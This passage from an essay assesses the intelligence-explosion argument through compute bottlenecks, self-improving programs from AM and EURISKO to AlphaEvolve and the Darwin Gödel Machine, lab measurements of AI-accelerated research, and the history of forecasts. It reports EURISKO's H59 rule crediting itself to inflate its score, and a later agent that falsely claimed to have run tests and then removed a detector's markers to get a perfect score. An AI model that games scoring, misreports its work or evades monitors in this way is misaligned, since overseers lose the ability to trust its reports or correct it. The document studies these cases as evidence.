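Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so they could examine how the companies changed their mix of computers and staff.

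One version of the analysis uses computing power as the input. As its price fell, companies used much more of it per employee, which gives an estimated elasticity of 2.58. This estimate implies that labor can easily replace computing power, and that a software explosion is possible if research pays off well enough.

In the other version, the input is experiments near the size of the largest models. These experiments became more expensive because the models grew faster than computing power got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that more staff couldn't replace the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing. With an elasticity below 1, an explosion would require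 new ideas to become so much easier to find that even a constant number of human researchers could start one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the figures for research computing are partly assumed. A news report had put OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 at a third of its spending on training, so Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which conflicts with Davidson's claim that it fell. Whitfill and Wu admit that the estimate could be "badly wrong".

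The higher estimate is also fragile. When they calculated the price of computing differently, it dropped to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, though they describe their results as qualitatively similar in all the checks. With data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, but the margin of error included 1. The estimate for large experiments stayed near or below zero in every check, but most of the checks relied on the same assumption about research computing.

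More efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck in the second version. They reduce the compute a large experiment needs, but if the company uses the same gain to train a more capable model, the next large experiment has to be more ambitious too. A company could avoid this by keeping its best model at the same level for a while and testing ideas on copies that need less and less compute, but that would postpone better models.

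Much therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what works in a large model from tests on small ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. They accept that a software explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't think anyone knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better methods might extend this. But small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales.

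AI research also uses computing power in several ways, and a company short of chips has to choose between them. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the computing used to run experiments, to run AI systems as researchers, and to train new models. A million artificial researchers would occupy chips that could have run their experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can take over the thinking in AI research, but leaves bottlenecks in training and experiments to later work.

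Some delays would remain even with unlimited chips. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. They calculate that if research paid off as well as recent estimates suggest and no other bottleneck appeared, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks, less than half the length of one training run. To keep up that pace, the machines would have to shorten the runs or find improvements that don't require a new one. Developers already improve finished models with further training, but nobody knows how far that can go.

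## How well have programs improved programs so far?

People have written programs that improve programs since the 1970s, so this part of the argument can be compared with actual results. The systems differ in what they could change, how their changes were judged, and how much of the work people still did.

### AM and the shortness of LISP

Douglas Lenat's first attempt, in 1976, was a program called AM, short for Automated Mathematician. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute its power to its many heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM used some of these to choose promising topics and experiments, and others to rate how useful or interesting its discoveries were. It added the good discoveries to its vocabulary.

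AM stored each mathematical concept as a short LISP program that tested whether something was an example of that concept. It created new concepts by altering a program and looking at what the new version described. Lenat's *EURISKO* gives the example of a "set of sets", where the program tests whether an object is a set whose members are all sets. By replacing "set" with "list", AM could get a test for a similar but more general concept, which it could then investigate. AM got as far as arithmetic, but Lenat attached little significance to this because he had given it the idea of a collection that can contain the same thing twice, which is the natural way to represent the numbers in a sum.

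AM could invent concepts, but it couldn't invent powerful new heuristics for the fields those concepts opened up. As its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, changing them rarely produced anything sensible, though it often had when they were short. Lenat wrote that AM's success looked much more like "a fluke" once he came to think it had worked largely because LISP and mathematics are so closely related that a small change to a short LISP program often gives another meaningful piece of mathematics.

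Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem close, yet "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to explain its successes and failures. Haase gave Lenat more credit, noting that few AI researchers went back to explain a famous program's problems as Lenat did with EURISKO.

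### Heuristics that alter heuristics

AM lacked new heuristics, so Lenat set out to write a program, EURISKO, that could discover them. EURISKO stored each heuristic as a concept, so a heuristic that could modify a mathematical concept could also modify another heuristic, or itself.

At first the results were terrible. A heuristic consisted of a condition and an action, each of which could be more than a page of LISP. Changing such a block of code almost always ruined it, because LISP is closely related to mathematics but not to rules of thumb. Lenat then split each heuristic into dozens of small labeled parts, such as a quick test of whether the rule might be relevant and an instruction about what to print at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and EURISKO began to produce useful rules.

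In one experiment, EURISKO applied a heuristic for generalizing anything that often succeeds to another heuristic, H12, which had succeeded many times. H12's quick relevance test required several conditions to hold together, and EURISKO changed it so that any one of them was enough. The new rule passed its quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It kept records of how well these rules did, and two lasted, including one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

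EURISKO did improve its means of improvement, which AM could not do, but the gains were uneven. In about 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics, it examined a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. None of the 11 was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. When it edited its own LISP functions, it sometimes made them faster, but most of its changes were useless or introduced errors. Lenat had also made the program's main control loop rewritable by the program itself. Every attempt to rewrite it produced bugs, which he blamed partly on EURISKO's inadequate mastery of programming.

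The way EURISKO judged changes was also a problem. It scored the worth of each concept and rule, up to about 1,000, and one of its first new heuristics, H59, soon reached 999. Lenat was excited until he found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture. Because the rules had access to all the code, including any safeguard written in the same way, Lenat put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it.

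### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO became famous for its success in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. In the 1981 national tournament, each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of ships, and the rules ran to more than a hundred pages. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles between them and looked for general principles that explained why the winner won, which it then used to design the next fleets.

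Most players entered about 20 large, fast ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left the enemy with 15 ships and EURISKO with 81. After four exchanges, the enemy had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. The fleet won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a very different fleet.

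This took a great deal of human work. Lenat added 146 concepts about the game by hand. EURISKO ran for 1,300 hours, and every 12 hours or so he reviewed the results, removed heuristics he thought bad and rewarded those he liked. He divided the credit 60 to 40 in his own favor and added that neither he nor the program could have won alone. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* gives the program more of the credit, saying that it discovered fleet principles itself "with some help" from its inventor.

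Lenat also acknowledged that the program had found mostly loopholes. Under the rules of Traveller, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. This was a real discovery about the game's rules, but it would be useless for building a navy.

Others have had trouble checking how much EURISKO contributed because, according to LessWrong, its code and technical specifications didn't come out until Lenat's death in 2023. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* therefore proposes testing whether ordinary methods could have produced the same victory. It adds that Lenat's later work based on EURISKO doesn't seem to have had other practical benefits.

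In 1983, Lenat had not yet drawn the lesson about small pieces of knowledge that Hanson cited in 1998. He thought new heuristics mattered less than a representation in which small changes usually make sense, and that a program had to keep extending this representation as it went on. EURISKO could do some of this, finding about one new kind of labeled part for every seven heuristics. But Lenat named only two of the eight kinds of task it had tried, Traveller and three-dimensional chip design, as ones where it had found both valuable new concepts and useful new heuristics.

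He also said that such a program should work in a little-explored field, must be able to run or simulate its own experiments, and needs ways to propose ideas, discard bad ones early and evaluate the rest. He admitted that the argument was circular, since he had drawn these conditions from the cases they were supposed to explain. The conditions still describe the later successes rather well.

### AlphaEvolve and the 1 percent

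A program that modifies code needs a good source of sensible changes to try. Language models provide one, because training on an enormous amount of human-written code has taught them which edits a programmer might plausibly make.

DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A person gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve picks some of the best versions so far and shows them to DeepMind's Gemini language models, which propose edits. It runs the edited programs, scores them and keeps the promising ones as starting points for the next round. This is close to EURISKO's procedure in Traveller, except that a language model replaces the mutation rules and no one removes bad ideas every morning.

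Besides the faster method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices, DeepMind reported results on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer to about three-quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources.

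AlphaEvolve sped up one important piece of Gemini's training software by 23 percent, which cut the total training time by 1 percent. This result bears most directly on Good's chain, because a language model helped to speed up the training of its successors. But halving the training time would take 69 such savings in a row, and engineers would presumably find the later ones harder. Faster training also doesn't make the next model a better programmer unless the company uses the savings to make it more capable. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each cycle of improvement took months.

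AlphaEvolve can only work on problems where a computer can score the results, such as the speed of a program or the size of a mathematical construction. People chose the problems, wrote the scoring programs and decided whether to use the results. AlphaEvolve didn't propose a new way to train a language model, and no quick, low-compute test could have shown whether such a proposal was good.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

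In the same month, researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a program that edits itself more directly. They named it the Darwin Gödel Machine because it can rewrite its own code, like the Gödel machine, but uses trial and selection instead of proof.

It starts with a simple coding agent, which is a language model together with the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent reads records of its failures on programming tasks, suggests an improvement to its own code and writes it. The researchers' software then tests the new agent. Any version that can still edit code goes into an archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Each round begins from a version chosen from the archive, so a change that looks bad at first can lead to a good one later. Versions that score higher or have fewer descendants are more likely to be chosen.

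Over 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on a second test that covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to make several attempts at a task and choose among them. Some of these improvements also helped when the researchers switched to a different language model.

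The researchers also tested whether self-improvement mattered by having the original agent write all the changes, so that later agents could get better at the tasks but not at making changes. Progress was slower. This is fairly good evidence for the feedback in Yudkowsky's description of a seed AI, since a better coder was also better at improving coders. But it comes from one kind of task, and a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost some $22,000, which limits how often anyone can repeat it.

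The Darwin Gödel Machine could change how it used its language model but not the model itself, which supplied most of its intelligence. People also set the tests and the rules for choosing parents, and the program couldn't change those either. Its final score was about as good as that of the best open-source agents people had designed by then. Ordinary model development soon raised scores further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that models had gone from low single digits on SWE-bench to the top of the scale in two years. The largest gains therefore came from improving the model, which the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't do.

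Something similar to H59 happened in a later system. Its agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they hadn't, so the researchers asked the system to fix this and set up a detector that looked for certain markers in the agents' records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade this. The detector no longer worked and the problem remained, which people noticed only because they read the code.

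### Anthropic's measurements

Since 2025, the most important experiments have taken place inside the companies that build language models. AI systems there work alongside people on the real training software, and no controlled test separates the AI's contribution from the humans'. Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves.

Anthropic has published the most. The table combines measurements from *When AI builds itself* with the index that the company introduced in September 2026.

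| Measure | Earlier | Later | How Anthropic judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80 percent, May 2026 | Company records |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 | Timing, with checks for correct results |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26 percent, late 2025 | 76 percent, May 2026 | Claude's assessment |
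| Claude's next step better than the researcher's | 51 percent, November 2025 | 64 percent, April 2026 | Claude's assessment |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1 percent, February 2026 | 26 percent, August 2026 | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |

The 52-fold speed-up is the clearest case of superhuman work, since a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up on the same task. Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have already tuned the software that trains large models. AlphaEvolve's gain there was only 1 percent.

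The comparison of next steps tests judgment, which Anthropic regards as the main thing Claude still lacks. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, compared the two choices. Because the sample included only poor choices by researchers, the 64 percent result doesn't mean that Claude's judgment was better than theirs. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

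Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents research whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The company scored the supervised strong model on a scale from the weak model's own performance (0 percent) to what the strong model achieves when people train it on correct answers (100 percent). Two researchers reached about 23 percent in roughly a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and decided how to score it, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. The result is impressive, but the agents were working on a problem that came with a score, which AlphaEvolve also needs.

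### What it means to "lead" a quarter of the work

The September index covers everything Anthropic counts as AI research and development, including work without a score. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as one of three measures that would help the public follow what happens inside such companies. Its scale, from Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL4 means that AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which is what "leads" refers to. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. By August, more than 90 percent of the work had reached AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

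The jump from under 1 to 26 percent in six months could partly reflect how the index works, because a small improvement can move many tasks from just below the line between AL3 and AL4 to just above it. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI rate AI's work carries risk.

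Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, which is only loosely related to how fast the work goes. If the 26 percent took no time, everything else took as long as before, and the tasks had to be done one after another, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervising AI takes time and the experiments still have to run.

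### Eight times the code, less than twice the speed

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI has sped up its work get smaller as the measure gets closer to research progress. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In March, 130 employees on its research teams estimated how much more they produced with the company's best model than without AI. The median answer was about four times, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast. In the system card for Claude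 Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI.

The last two estimates are the most recent, so weaker models can't explain the decline. Part of it probably comes from the survey. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, ran a controlled trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when they had actually taken 19 percent longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites METR's earlier research on how difficult it is to get calibrated answers from surveys of this kind.

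More would have predicted the rest, since the slower steps still set the pace. Anthropic found that its engineers couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and that its staff had far more ideas than they could pursue. Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, but the fixes, though useful, didn't bring the next model four years closer.

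AI's effect on the speed of research is modest today, but it could become substantial well before AI automates all research. METR criticized the February risk report for overlooking this. Cunningham and colleagues similarly judge that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers can't check it for themselves. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The size of the effect is therefore hard to determine even with access to the records.

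### OpenAI's intern and two rejected studies

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities. Of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed, more than half had needed human intervention. That is consistent with the word "intern", and it makes the company's plan to have an automated researcher by March 2028 look demanding.

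Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to independent research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

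Two studies are too few to estimate a failure rate. Authors who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach, but they are also best placed to notice a weak experiment. The result fits Anthropic's account that Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment as well as a skilled person but is much worse at choosing what is worth doing. It also suggests that the agents that studied weak supervision did so much better because they could see from a score after each attempt whether they were getting closer.

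In his September 2026 essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam asked why there was no sign of one. On his reading, OpenAI's results on real research tasks had stayed flat, although the models' general scores kept rising. If he is right, research ability, on which the argument most depends, has been improving more slowly than the abilities that are easiest to test. But flat results are weaker evidence than they seem, because if a task counts as solved only when every step succeeds, models can get better at most of the steps for some time before the score moves.

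Anthropic responds to this kind of doubt by arguing that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Most progress, it says, comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well. This is Hanson's old view that intelligence depends on many small improvements, but he used it to argue against a sudden leap, while Anthropic uses it to argue for acceleration. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because someone still has to decide which of the many possible improvements to pursue, and bad choices waste the limited supply of chips.

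### Good's third link, in pieces

The third step in the argument is that a mind more intelligent than its designers can design a better one. Programs have already done parts of this. AlphaEvolve improved software used to train its successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine modified itself in ways that made it better at further self-improvement, though its language model stayed fixed. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code used to build the next Claude, but it doesn't supervise any of the work alone.

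No one has yet reported a system that chose what its successor should be, trained it and found it better, without people setting the goal and judging the result. Good assumed a machine that surpasses its designers at design as a whole, and the systems that now help to build their successors don't do that. They are far better than their designers at making a given program faster but, on the evidence of Kirgis and colleagues, worse at deciding what a study should show. Good's link has therefore not been tested in the form he gave it. People have observed a weaker relation that he didn't discuss, in which a machine that is worse than its designers in some respects helps them design the next one faster.

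The evidence is even thinner for the fourth and fifth links, which concern a long run of such steps. Lenat had to give EURISKO new concepts for each new field. After 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine was near the level of human-designed agents. Each successive Claude model has done more of the work on the next, but Anthropic's staff and supply of chips grew over the same period, so the sequence doesn't show how much each model contributed. Holding staff and chips constant would show this, but no company has an obvious commercial reason to do so.

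## How have the forecasts fared, and why was the idea compared to religion?

The early writers also said when they expected superhuman machines, and most of their dates have now passed. For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original texts of many AI forecasts and found that Good had given several dates. The table lists the best-known forecasts in their authors' words, except Moravec's first, which is in Vinge's.

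| Forecaster | Wording | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" in "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | Did not happen |
| Good, 1962 | "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | Did not happen |
| Good, 1965 | "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century" | Did not happen |
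| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10" | Did not happen |
| Moravec, as of 1992 | "ten to forty years away from hardware parity" with the brain | Right, by his own estimate of the brain |
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | Still open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Brain-scale hardware "in cheap machines in the 2020s" | Right about speed, not yet about memory |
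| Yudkowsky, 1998 | "Singularity 2005", which was "not a prediction" but "a target date" | Target missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Superhuman AI "inside of five years", given a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project | Nobody tried it on those terms |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | A target of "2010, with 2005 being preferable" | Target missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | "I set the date for the Singularity" as 2045 | Still open |

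Good estimated in 1959 that his machine was about 20 years away, in 1962 that it was 16 years away and in 1970 that it was 24 years away, so the predicted wait had not shortened after eleven years. He offered the 1962 date "for what it is worth" and estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Many other forecasters have predicted a similar wait. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that more than a third of the published forecasts they examined put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years ahead.

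Moravec did much better because he was forecasting hardware. By his figure for the brain, supercomputers reached parity in 2005. That was 13 years after a workshop where, according to Vinge, most participants had accepted Moravec's range. Cheap machines have since reached that speed too. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, which went on sale for $999 in January 2025, performs more than 10¹⁴ low-precision operations per second. But it has only 16 gigabytes of memory, and Moravec thought the brain had 100,000.

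Vinge's forecast runs to the end of 2030. The abstract of his essay set an earlier date, saying that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", or by 2023. In a 2003 note, Vinge still considered the range ending in 2030 reasonable. He had also written that if no singularity was coming, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the work of designing it. Processors' clock speeds did stop rising in about 2005, but this was because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers put more processors on each chip, and total computing power kept growing.

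### Wrong about the date or wrong about the reasons?

A missed date doesn't necessarily weaken the argument. Good could have been wrong about when people would build an ultraintelligent machine but right that it would design a better one. Even the claim about speed, the fifth link in the argument, concerns what happens after machines reach the human level, so a late start isn't evidence against it.

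When a forecaster derives a date from an argument, the date can test that argument. Bostrom, for example, based his dates on hardware and expected the software to follow fairly soon. The hardware arrived roughly on schedule but the software didn't, so his mistake was assuming that the hardware would bring the software. Vinge made less of this mistake, because he expected the software to take many false starts and thought machines would wake up only when the hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain.

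Yudkowsky's five-year claim is harder to judge because it assumed he would have a Manhattan Project, which he never got. In the same post, he said that he could probably do it in ten years with much less computing power than a brain, using a substantial part of the internet as it was in 1998. His estimate depended on knowing how to write the program. He published a more developed theory of general intelligence in a book chapter written in 2002, and he has since said that it isn't useful for building an AI from scratch. The claim therefore failed because he didn't have the design he thought he had, which is a more basic problem than optimism about dates.

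People who forecast AI today still disagree by decades:

- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted when an AI would build its own successor without any human involvement. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance at about 30 percent by 2027 and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028.
- On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,900 people had predicted the date of the "first general AI system" by July 2026. Their combined forecast was October 2032.
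- The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 among experts, assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. Its definition is demanding, because the AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The different definitions explain some of the disagreement. But if Clark and the experts were both right, a machine would build its successor in 2028, and its descendants would still need 22 years to surpass good professionals at office work. Good's explosion would then be very slow, or would improve machine design without improving much else, so someone who accepts his argument can't easily accept both forecasts. Neither Clark nor the experts are ideal judges, since Clark's company is trying to build such systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself says that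 recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### A small circle

The forecasts are also less independent than they look. Muehlhauser sorted a collection of 65 forecasts and found that 18 came from a "relatively tight-knit group of futurists" of the 1990s, who met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4 or corresponded regularly with people who did. Another 23 came from interviews that one transhumanist, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012, and five came from the earliest AI scientists. Contractors working with MIRI had assembled the original collection, and Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, belonged to the 1990s group. Muehlhauser thought that people from another circle, such as machine learning researchers, might have collected quite different forecasts.

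Members of such a group can easily overestimate how widely others share their views. When Hanson remarked in September 1998 that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth, Yudkowsky objected that he had many allies elsewhere. He named Moravec and Drexler as fellow "Strong Singularitarians" and said he couldn't think of a major technologist in the field who knew the strong version and preferred the soft one. But in his replies to the commentators, Vinge described Moravec's scenario as a soft takeoff, in which old-style humans keep the Earth while others compete fiercely elsewhere. Any agreement among the technologists would also have been weak evidence, because people who expect a technology to transform the world are more likely to work on it.

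Yudkowsky knew that each participant saw the singularity through his own profession. In a post included in Finney and colleagues, he parodies the King James Bible. The singularity appears to a mathematician as self-reference, to a nanotechnologist as control over matter, and to an economist as subject to the laws of economics. Yudkowsky includes himself as the "cognitive engineer" who places intelligence above everything else. Each man trusts his own field most, and they are "still debating" when the parody ends.

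### Techno-transcendentalism

Participants in the 1998 symposium compared the idea to religion themselves, well before the comparison became a common way to dismiss it. David Brin placed the singularity in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state of existence through knowledge and skill rather than prayer or moral discipline. His earlier examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, the nuclear enthusiasts of the 1950s and campaigners for space colonies. He noticed that these hopes often came with contempt for ordinary society, which is frequently unkind to "bright philosophers, or nerds."

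Brin then said he too believed in a coming singularity, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept." Weapons of mass destruction were spreading, and he thought only a rapid growth in wisdom could save humanity. He also cited signs that people in the West were becoming wiser. But the awfulness of the alternative is a reason to hope for a singularity, not to expect one, and many people in the history he recounted had mistaken reasons for hope for reasons to expect something.

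Max More saw the same attraction and wrote that the idea combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes." He concluded only that anything so appealing deserved critical examination, and the rest of his comment is about experiments, money and organizations. Damien Sullivan went further, writing that he had seen nothing to suggest that belief in minds we are intrinsically unable to understand was "anything more than religious faith."

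Anders Sandberg complained that many discussions closed with the remark that nobody could predict anything about the world after the singularity. He said this ended inquiry, just as believers end it with "It is the Will of God". Both Hanson and the writer Damien Broderick quoted this complaint. Sandberg added that people who saw the singularity as destiny felt helpless before it. Hanson reported that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyze what would come afterwards, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans instead. Vinge replied that he liked such speculation himself, and that if the takeoff was soft it was "a matter of life and death" to engage in it.

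Vinge was also unusually frank about his motives. He suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs", and he thought that any thinker who denied such a bias was deceiving himself. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment for the symposium, which called the last stage of the singularity the "Techno-Rapture", and he took this as a reason to be careful. Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable. Vinge observed that this pair of claims had driven many successful ideologies, whether or not the claims were true, but added that sometimes they are.

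### What later scholars made of it

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which deals largely with the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil. He found that these books share a structure with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Writers in both traditions feel alienated from the present world, divide reality into good and bad, and expect a new world in which people will have better bodies. Geraci also argued that these promises help AI and robotics researchers win prestige and money. In *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?* (2012), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked whether the hope of living on as a computer program belonged to science. Both critiques are strongest when applied to uploading and immortality. Good's argument needs neither, since a series of machines could far surpass human intelligence without anyone being uploaded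 or becoming immortal.

Selmer Bringsjord, who had argued against Chalmers from the theory of computation, wrote *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012) with two colleagues. They compared belief in an intelligence explosion with belief in miracles. They found no adequate argument for it from reason or evidence, and concluded that believers rely on faith. But they said this did not mean the singularity won't happen. Their conclusion holds only if they are right about the arguments, so it can't replace examining them.

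The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more political criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven related movements, including transhumanism, extropianism and singularitarianism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to early twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the movements' utopian hopes drive companies to build general-purpose AI, at the expense of people it harms today. They also argue that engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. This argument doesn't depend on the movements' history.

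James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already replied to an earlier version of the idea in 2023, comparing it to a conspiracy theory and pointing to transhumanists on the political left. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), the writer Ozy Brennan objected that the label lumps together people who disagree. This objection has some force, because a bundle that includes both people who want to build superintelligence quickly and people who want to stop it doesn't explain very well why companies are building it.

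Criticism of this kind can show that people had reasons besides the evidence to believe in the singularity, which makes their confidence less informative. It can also suggest where they may have used evidence selectively. Alexander Chislenko gave an example in 1998. Futurists had first plotted population growth, then energy use, then expansion into space, and each time all of history had seemed to lead up to that curve. When the curve flattened, they moved on to another, and computing power was the latest. Vinge granted the point but replied that computing power, unlike the earlier quantities, had a special connection with superhuman intelligence.

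If forecasters were biased by the hope that AI would rescue them from death, they should tend to predict that it will arrive just before they expect to die. Kevin Kelly suggested in 2007 that they do this. Armstrong and Sotala looked for the pattern in their collection of forecasts and didn't find it, though the collection has the weaknesses that Muehlhauser described.

Such criticism can't show that the conclusion is false. A sick person may believe in a new drug out of desperation, but only a trial can show whether it works. Whether each machine could design a better one depends on how hard minds are to improve, not on the hopes of people on a mailing list.

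### What Yudkowsky took back

In his 1998 comment, Yudkowsky warned readers that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity", and that he would side with the new minds if he had to choose between them and people. He reasoned that a more intelligent mind would be better at working out what is truly good, more likely to be influenced by it, and better able to bring it about. If such a mind exterminated people, he argued, it would have reasons that those people would accept if they were intelligent enough. He therefore thought that programmers should not impose goals on an AI.

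He saw that this argument assumes that moral truths exist and that any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover them. If there are no such truths, he wrote, "I could be suicidally wrong". In the same symposium, Bostrom called it a mistake to suppose that a being will adopt some worthy goal once it is intelligent enough. He thought the only implausible thing about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches was that anyone would build it.

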